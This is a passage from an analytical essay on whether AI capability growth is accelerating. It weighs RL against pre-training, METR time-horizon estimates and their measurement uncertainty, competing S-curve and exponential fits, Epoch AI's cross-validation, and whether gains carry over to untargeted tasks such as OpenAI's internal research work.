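The test also covers only code. Newer models may have trained on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on this test without making them much better at anything else. Microsoft has since tested its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The progress represented by a fall of 0.15 is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. If the exponent in the compute scaling law given earlier also held for code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would equal about a 6-fold increase in effective compute if that minimum were 0.3, and more than a 70-fold increase if it were 0.6.

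The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with the steady yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues found without written reasoning. Their trend implies about a 6.5-fold increase over the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Post-training may have improved direct answers after all, or progress may have been much more uneven than a fitted line suggests. Their interval is wide enough to allow for that.

### Scoring the forecasts

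Several people made dated predictions about whether the faster growth would last. All of those in the table concern METR's 50% time horizon.

| Forecast | Prediction | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling about every 170 days, reaching two weeks of work | Start of 2028 |
| RL as a one-time effect, August 2025 | If the gains from RL stop soon, the old trend moves forward by less than a year | No fixed date |
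| Return to the old trend, early 2026 | Growth slows in 2026 and goes back to seven-month doublings in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles | End of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours | End of 2026 |

Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) after GPT-5 had disappointed him. He had thought that large-scale RL might bring 8-hour horizons by then. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, but noted that the data also fit a one-time bump at o3 followed by something closer to the old pace.

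His forecast has been too slow so far. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives a horizon of about 7.5 hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, even doubling every 170 days would reach two weeks (80 working hours) by about May 2027, seven months earlier than he forecast. He also gave a 25% chance of a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require doubling every 96 days. METR's estimate of the recent trend is now at least that fast.

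But the case against Greenblatt rests heavily on one uncertain measurement, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 5.3, a doubling time of roughly 157 days, which is close to what he expected. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the horizon in two and a half months. But the bottom of the estimate's 95% interval is 5.3 hours, which would mean no progress since Opus 4.5.

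The August 2025 forecast of a one-time jump follows from the catch-up argument. RL compute would soon match pre-training compute, the steeper slope would end, and AI would return to its old rate of progress, less than a year ahead of the old trend. Doubling GPT-4's 3.5 minutes every 196 days gives about 2.5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate of twelve hours is 2.3 doublings more, a lead of about 15 months. At the bottom of METR's interval the lead would be only seven months, so the forecast looks wrong but could still be right. It also depends on RL gains stopping soon, and its defenders can say that they have not stopped yet.

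The early-2026 forecast used the same mechanism but allowed for a much bigger gain. If horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Growth would then slow as RL took up a sizeable part of the compute budget.

METR's chart is little help in testing this because the best models are near or past the limit of what it can measure, but the ECI still works at this level. Epoch AI's scores rise from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October, or about 7 points a year. That was nearly back to the 6 points a year of the older, non-reasoning models, as expected if reasoning models brought a one-time jump. Then the best score climbed to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 18 points a year. Each score can be off by a couple of points,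 so growth rates over a few months are rough, but nothing in the first half of 2026 looks like the start of a slowdown. The predicted return to seven-month doublings could still happen by the end of 2027.

Cotra changed her forecast within two months, persuaded less by the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6 than by the tasks it had completed. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that they would by then complete half of tasks that take people over 100 hours.

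To go from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every 107 days. At METR's 131-day pace since 2023, it would reach about 68 hours. At the old 196-day pace, it would reach about 38, just inside the range Cotra gave in January. The year-end figure would therefore be a good test of whether the speed-up had lasted, but METR's suite can't measure the difference between 38 hours and 100. Cotra expected that her colleagues might struggle to build long enough tasks, and her forecast period may end this month without a clear score.

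Data from real work is less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks to show that the length of task its AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as forecasts of useful work. It is weaker evidence that growth has slowed, because showing a slowdown would require figures from earlier years on the same tasks.

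### A second cause in 2026

Even a perfect measurement of growth in 2026 would not show how much RL contributed, because the base models also began to improve again that year. From April to October 2025, while OpenAI's base models were still close to GPT-4's level, the ECI grew at nearly its old rate. Growth sped up when the base models improved. We would see this pattern if the gains from RL had mostly ended by late 2025 and pre-training then drove the faster growth. In that case, RL did bring a one-time gain, as some people predicted, but they were wrong about the overall trend because better base models sped it up.

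Timing alone can't prove what caused the acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in June 2026, and OpenAI's graph doesn't cover Anthropic's base models. But OpenAI's best model scored almost as high, so the acceleration included OpenAI, whose base models we know about. Better base models can also make RL more productive, which would make the contributions of base models and RL hard to separate even in principle.

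OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI's help with the research. It doesn't give separate figures for research and compute, so it's hard to tell whether the faster fall in 2026 supports the scaling claim or the renewal claim.

A developer could separate the effects of RL and pre-training by applying its 2026 RL to an older base model, such as GPT-5.2's, and testing the result against the current model with the same budget for each task. If the older base model performed nearly as well as the current one, RL would still be driving the growth. If it stayed close to its 2025 level, RL would already have produced most of the gains it could on that base model, and 2026's growth would have come mainly from better pre-training.

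## What curve fitting can and cannot tell apart

Outsiders can't run that experiment because they have neither the older base model nor the newer training recipe, so many have looked at the shape of the growth curve instead. If capability follows an S-curve, a good enough fit should show where it will level off. Several people have tried this with METR's time horizons, and their answers depend heavily on how they measured error and which models they included.

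### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The logistic curve is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). While y is a small fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. The curve falls behind the exponential it started as by exactly the fraction y/L, so at a tenth of its ceiling it is a tenth too low.

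| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Shortfall against the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 doublings |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 doublings |
| 25% | 75% | 0.4 doublings |
| 50% (inflection) | 50% | 1 doubling |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 doublings |

METR (2026) reports that its time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. At its inflection point, a logistic curve's relative growth rate has fallen by half, but the curve is only a factor of two below the exponential it initially followed. A single measurement there could therefore still be consistent with the exponential.

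More measurements give a better estimate of the early growth rate, but they may not help estimate the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so a forecaster who sees only that stretch can't tell them apart even with perfect data. Fitting a logistic to that stretch would still produce a ceiling, but the number would come from assuming that the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

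Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Before the true inflection point, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Forecasters have made the same mistake with real data. They have predicted many times since the 1950s that world oil production was about to peak, and a sigmoid fit published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number reached by September 2021.

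The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the bias behind such errors. Whatever program a forecaster uses, the fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. A fitted inflection close to the present is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, because the method tends to produce one anyway. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic to its own data. When only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

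### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues, whose theorem about products of S-curves came up earlier, fitted several curves to METR's data in February 2026. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. METR had fitted a sigmoid in its original paper, with an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

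That date depends largely on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% overestimate counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On METR's old task suite, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has one of 173 minutes, so a 20% error is about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After squaring, the error for the newer model counts about 1,000 times as much.

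The last few models therefore determine the fit almost entirely. Only four of the 15 had horizons above an hour, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters. The horizon also happened to rise fairly slowly across those four, from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, a doubling time of about eight months.

The earlier models hardly constrain the curve. A logistic with its inflection in June 2025 that passes close to the latest models would give GPT-4 a horizon of less than 15 seconds. That error of about 5 minutes adds little to the sum of squared errors, but on a logarithmic scale it is more than four doublings. A logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. For both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its intervals run from about half to about twice the estimate.

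Ge and colleagues also compared how closely each curve fitted the data. Their squared errors imply that the sigmoid typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that fits the estimates this closely is probably following noise. Ge and colleagues also scored each curve on the models they had used to fit it, where an extra parameter can only improve the fit. METR's exponential was at a further disadvantage because METR had chosen it to minimise a different kind of error.

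Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how little we can learn from these scores about the shape of growth. They built a two-part model out of exponentials, which reduces to a single exponential if its reasoning term is zero. If both models were fitted and scored on the same criterion, it could never fit worse than METR's line. But its squared error was more than eight times as large, because they fitted it to the agents' successes and failures and scored it on minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and call the in-sample scoring a key limitation.

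### Testing the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so we can calculate the single sigmoid's limit. On the old suite, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. Interpolating between them puts the curve at about 103 minutes at its inflection in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

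Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on that suite. The interval around that estimate started at 1.8 hours, so this result alone could have been a fluke. METR measured later models only on its new suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. To compare those models with the sigmoid's ceiling, we can raise the ceiling by the same 55%, to about 5.4 hours.

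Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, more than twice the raised ceiling, although the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, exceeds the ceiling much more clearly. Its horizon is 16 hours or more, about three times the raised ceiling and more than four times the original one.

So the single sigmoid failed as a forecast within months. Astral Codex Ten compares it with official projections that repeatedly showed solar power installations levelling off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. Both sets of forecasters were right that the trend couldn't last forever, but they kept predicting that it would bend soon.

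### The two-part model is harder to reject

The other main fit by Ge and colleagues multiplies a sigmoid for base ability by a term for reasoning, which follows its own sigmoid. It places the inflection for base ability on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models, and the inflection for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's original seven-month doubling trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

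A rough calculation gives its ceiling. The projected horizon in June 2026 is about 6 hours, one doubling beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Half the gain from reasoning would remain, which could at most double the horizon. Base ability would already be past its inflection, so it could not double again. The plateau would then be around 12 hours, and at most about 24. Mythos Preview's 16 hours falls within that range, so METR's chart does not rule out this plateau.

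The model's path to the plateau fits the data less well. It implies a horizon of about 4 hours in February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month. METR's seven-month doubling trend also implied about 4 hours, so the result counts equally against both. Opus 4.6 can only support a faster exponential than the one METR first published.

Data outside METR's chart provide stronger evidence against the two-part model. If reasoning was approaching its inflection in June 2026 and base models had mostly leveled off, growth should have slowed in the first half of the year. Instead, the ECI rose faster, and OpenAI's base models began to improve again. Reasoning may still have roughly followed the curve Ge and colleagues drew, in which case only their assumption about base models was wrong.

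Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They did not present either fit as a forecast. They gave a later conference version a much bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeated that their goal was not a rigorous forecast. The later models show that the single sigmoid was wrong, but Ge and colleagues still have a good case that the data available in November 2025 could not rule it out.

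### Four shapes that fit equally well

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point with a fairer comparison. It estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four use the same task results and measure of fit, and they match the data about equally well. The data include GPT-5.2 but not the later Opus 4.6. In the table, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

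| Shape of growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

These dates are averages, and for each of the first three shapes the range around the average is a year or more. The author notes that these ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. None of the shapes allows the level to change randomly from year to year, as a random walk with drift would.

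The post didn't test a trend with a sudden change of slope. Korenblit, a data science student, added one in a comment and also allowed for errors in the human times. The fit put the change in early 2024. When Korenblit combined the broken line with a straight one, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win". The first reasoning models came out that September, so the date doesn't fit well with the view that they caused the acceleration, though a fit to so few models can easily misplace a break by several months.

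When the data can't show which curve a trend follows, Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters use Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend we know nothing else about will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. If the trend began seven years ago, one version of the rule gives a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

The answer depends on which trend we mean. If we count only the faster growth since September 2024, the trend is about 2.2 years old in December 2026, and the same formula gives a 48% chance that it will end within two years. So the rule can make AI progress as a whole look fairly durable while giving only roughly even odds that the recent speed-up, the part in dispute, will last another two years.

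### Epoch AI's test of the acceleration

A better way to compare curves is to test how well they predict the results of models they were not fitted to. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

It fitted eight curves to each: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that get steeper over time. The fastest-growing of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.

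Epoch AI scored the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting without knowledge of later results. For the time horizon, it started with models released up to January 2024, fitted all eight curves, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the time horizons of models released in the following six months. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a block of data, would change which curve did best.

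Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

This is the best statistical evidence that growth sped up, but it is weaker evidence that the speed-up will last. The jump is a one-time gain, and the steeper slope looks like a trend break. But the data cover only about 19 months of reasoning models, and over a period that short, the steep early part of an S-curve would also look like a steeper line.

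The study was also not designed to find a plateau. Apart from the line with a bend, none of the candidate curves slows down over time, including the one that fits a separate straight line to each kind of model. If one of these measures had begun to level off gently, no candidate could have described it well. A future version could easily add a saturating curve.

Cross-validation can't correct for choosing curves with hindsight. Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 when it decided to fit a separate line to them. It also points out that "reasoning" covers several changes that happened within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning. The fit gives a rough date for the shift but can't show how much each change contributed.

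On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Models in this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which would mean the acceleration is partly confined to the kinds of work developers trained for. The other explanation is that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so the earlier slope is too uncertain for a change to be detectable.

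### How far the measurements can move

All these fits use the horizons as data, but the horizons are estimates from another fit, and reasonable changes to the method can shift them a lot. Most of the examples below come from METR, and the last is from Lee.

| Change | Model | Horizon before | Horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task suite | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes (−57%) |
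| New task suite | GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (+55%) |
| Same tasks, different testing software | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in human task times | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 7.6 hours |
| One task added or removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours (before a March 2026 correction) | 8 or 20 hours |

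The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so it gives shorter doubling times than the old suite. METR thinks the new suite is an improvement but says its mix of task difficulty is probably slightly different.

Changes in method are more worrying when they affect the strongest models most, because they can then bend the trend line instead of only moving it up or down. In its March 2026 review of its method, METR found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent horizons and change the older ones less. METR's standard estimates give a doubling time of about three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which were released six months apart. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7.2 hours, the estimate from the private tasks alone, the doubling time was about six months, much closer to the original trend.

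There is no sign that the public tasks gave Opus 4.6 an unfair advantage. The difference comes mostly from five long machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR says the difference arises because a few tasks now have a large effect on the result.

The shape of the fitted curve can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when it performs better. Opus 4.6 fails a few very short tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, as we would expect when performance improves.

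Errors in the human times push the longest horizons up as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest tend to be the ones whose lengths were most overestimated. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite estimated to take at least 8 hours, METR had timed people on only five. METR's correction for these errors is very uncertain, and it can't rule out that the effect on the leading models is zero or as much as 60%.

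None of this casts doubt on the long-run growth. A 12-hour horizon is about 200 times GPT-4's, a far larger difference than any of these corrections could explain. Errors that all models share also partly cancel out when we compare models on the same tasks. METR's intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty in the trend.

Fithian's reanalysis estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, so the steady rise does not depend on that conversion. But ability has no natural unit, and the same progress is a straight line on the ability scale, so calling the growth exponential depends on choosing hours as the unit.

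The recent pace is much harder to settle than the long-run trend. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the current rate at about 10-fold a year and the earlier rate at about 3-fold. These rates correspond to doubling every 3.6 months and roughly every seven months, so the two paths differ by a factor of about three after a year. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. With intervals that wide, it would take more than two years for the gap between the paths to exceed the width of a single interval. In January 2026, before the best models had come so close to the limit of the task suite, a main author of the original study wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

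### Data that would separate the hypotheses

Longer tasks would be the most useful addition. No task in METR's suite takes more than 30 hours, so there is too little data to determine the right-hand side of the curve for the strongest models. Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and timing four people on each of 20 such tasks at least $640,000. Companies spend far more than that on training, but METR would also have to find experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for a month.

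With such tasks, a logistic slowdown would soon be detectable. The curve takes about 3.2 of its original doubling times to rise from half its ceiling to 90% of it, or roughly a year if the horizon was initially doubling every four months. Over that year, the exponential goes from twice the logistic curve's value to ten times it, a gap too large to attribute to METR's usual error. If progress in reasoning passed its inflection in June 2026 and nothing replaced it, the gap should be obvious by the second half of 2027.

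Even a clean exponential curve would not show whether growth depends on new techniques, because overlapping S-curves from successive techniques can add up to the same curve. To find out, developers would have to combine old base models with new post-training, and new base models with old post-training, every year and publish both sets of results.

A cheaper step would be to run more models from 2022 and 2023 on benchmarks such as WeirdML. A longer record from before the first reasoning models would show whether progress on these benchmarks failed to accelerate or whether the earlier trend was just too short to measure. This would have to happen soon, because developers withdraw old models. Some of the models on METR's original chart were no longer available by the time METR switched to its new suite.

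## Whether gains carry over beyond the tasks that were trained for

Even a curve that fit METR's chart perfectly would describe only the kinds of task on the chart. A technique can be a one-off trick because it brings only a one-time gain or because it helps with only one kind of task. A series of techniques of the second sort can keep benchmark scores rising for years.

Suppose a model at first fails all ten kinds of task in a benchmark. Every three months, the model's developers collect training data for one kind, and the model learns to do it. The score rises linearly, by ten points a quarter, for two and a half years, but the model gets no better at an eleventh kind of task that the benchmark leaves out.

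To detect whether gains carry over, we need a carry-over test, which measures progress on tasks that no developer targeted. If training doubles the time horizon on the targeted tasks and the horizon on the untargeted tasks also doubles, the gain has carried over in full. If the untargeted tasks show no improvement, the gain was limited to the targeted ones. A model passes if both horizons grow at the same rate, even if its horizon is 50 times shorter on the untargeted tasks.

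### Why an untargeted test is hard to find

METR's task suite is a poor test of whether gains carry over to tasks a model wasn't trained for. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that, in the range of task lengths that mattered for the leading models, most tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has said that it trains its Codex models for such work. The range held only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. A company could gain those successes without cheating by training on similar tasks bought from data vendors, which it has commercial reasons to do. Keeping test tasks private stops a model from memorising answers, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind.

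Inexpensive benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need a quick, reliable way to grade answers, so tasks that are easy to test are usually easy to train on too. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own finding of faster progress. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies focused their training and software can check the answers.

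The remaining tasks mostly need human graders, who are slow and expensive and may disagree with each other. Lee notes that goals at work often change along the way, and that colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether somebody did the job well.

### More training data or a few missing skills

Two arguments about why time horizons grow lead to different expectations about carry-over. According to one, horizons grow mainly because training data come to cover more of what long tasks require. Suppose a task is a chain of n steps and the model has the same chance q of failing at each. Its chance of finishing is then (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 50% at

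n₅₀ = ln 2 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.69/q.

If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each step, it has even odds of completing a 34-step task. At 1%, it has even odds of completing a 69-step task. So for the horizon to double at regular intervals, the failure rate per step must halve each time. A model seldom fails at a step if it has practised many like it. If the failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of relevant data, and developers multiply that data by the same factor every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

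On this account, most progress is limited to the kinds of tasks a model was trained on. Practice on software lets models complete longer software tasks but does little for medical research or negotiation, which need their own data. Growth within one field could still last a long time without new techniques if developers kept multiplying the amount of practice. That is easiest in programming and mathematics, where computers can generate and grade exercises. But practice uses compute, so growth would slow once compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute.

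The simplest version of the formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits METR's data poorly in at least one case. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. Failures must be less evenly spread than the formula assumes. One reason may be that some tasks contain a step the model can't do at all, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

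The opposing argument is that each doubling of task length may require fewer of those missing abilities than the last. A programmer needs many extra skills to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but may need only a few to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, such as keeping good records and noticing when a plan has failed. If this pattern holds and models learn at a steady rate, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

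Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling of the horizon requires 20 new skills, each later one requires 10% fewer, and models learn five skills a month. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.2 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. This only means that no task that people can do is too long for AI. Similarly, if we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think to beat them, the rating would become infinite when programs overtook people, even if their play was improving at the same pace as before.

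The assumption of steady learning is the weak part of this argument. Examples of very long tasks are rare, and each attempt takes a long time to produce a result. If each doubling needs 10% fewer skills than the last but each skill takes 11% longer to learn, every doubling takes about the same time, and growth is an ordinary exponential. Many skills also come in degrees, so a model may improve at them gradually for years.

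If the missing skills are general, a model that learns to keep track of a long project in software should also do better on long projects in other fields. The finite-skills argument therefore implies that performance on long tasks will improve in many fields together, whereas under the data-coverage argument, each field's rate of improvement will depend on how much training developers devote to it.

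### Other domains and messier work

METR compared AI time horizons across several fields in a July 2025 post. In science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, which were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

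Performance on computer use appears to be much lower but improving at about the same rate. Shared skills could explain this, but companies were also training models to operate computers, so the similar rates could reflect similar effort in each field. Self-driving provides little evidence about whether gains carry over because it uses a different kind of model with its own data. METR warned that the data behind many of these estimates were less reliable than its own.

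A second check compares cleaner and messier tasks within METR's suite. In its original paper, first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that it expected to separate real work from test problems and to affect AI agents' performance. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at similar speeds on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

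However, METR's test covered only a narrow range of messiness. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks have a penalty for mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. This is a fair warning about how capable AI is at ordinary jobs, but it doesn't show that AI is improving more slowly at them. Within the range METR could test, messiness lowered performance without much changing the rate of improvement.

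How strictly people grade the work matters at least as much. In August 2025, METR reported on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed its tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions.

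Requiring solutions to pass human review as well as automatic tests can drastically shorten a model's time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, a model's success rate could never exceed 50%. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be close to zero even if it could pass automatic tests on tasks that take people a week. This comparison is harsh, because maintainers reject some human work too. To learn how review affects the horizon's growth rate, we would need to know how the rejection rate changes from one generation of models to the next.

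### Judgment without quick feedback

In their November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

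RL offers an obvious explanation. A program can check within minutes whether code passes its tests, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good, and experts may still disagree. So a developer can give a model thousands of attempts at problems like coding for every attempt at problems like choosing a research direction.

Even so, models' work on evaluation design improved. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is some evidence of carry-over, because a program can't easily grade such work. It is not conclusive, since companies want to automate AI research and may have trained models on this kind of work. Two verbal ratings also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard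 to establish.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Another approach is to count how often agents succeed at real work that people give them. OpenAI published such figures for its own researchers' tasks in November 2026. The last two rows of the table are estimates from fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, not figures from OpenAI. The fit uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups.

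| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than the 131-day doubling time on METR's suite since 2023 but faster than its long-run 196 days. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve of success against task length flattened as it shifted towards longer tasks. With only two success rates per month, no data are left to check the fit, and the 80% figures also require a long extrapolation to short tasks. Still, the same data can suggest fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate we choose.

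The rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the overall figures don't show. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's findings, and three come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rows include both broad categories and specific tasks.

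| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, even though programming is the field in which companies have trained models hardest. Ease of checking therefore doesn't fully explain the ranking, since it would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. The low rate doesn't refute the data-coverage argument, because code for serving models at OpenAI's scale is probably quite unlike most programming exercises. The rows may also differ in typical task length, in which case the ranking partly reflects how much work each task involves.

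OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over to agents. The success rate could go up as researchers learn what agents are good at and choose more suitable tasks, or down as they come to trust agents and give them harder ones. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It found that people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

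OpenAI has announced that it wants to automate its own research, so that research is also a targeted test. But researchers choose these tasks because they need the work done, not because the tasks are easy to grade. That makes them better evidence about carry-over than another programming benchmark would be.

### Naam's comparison with real work

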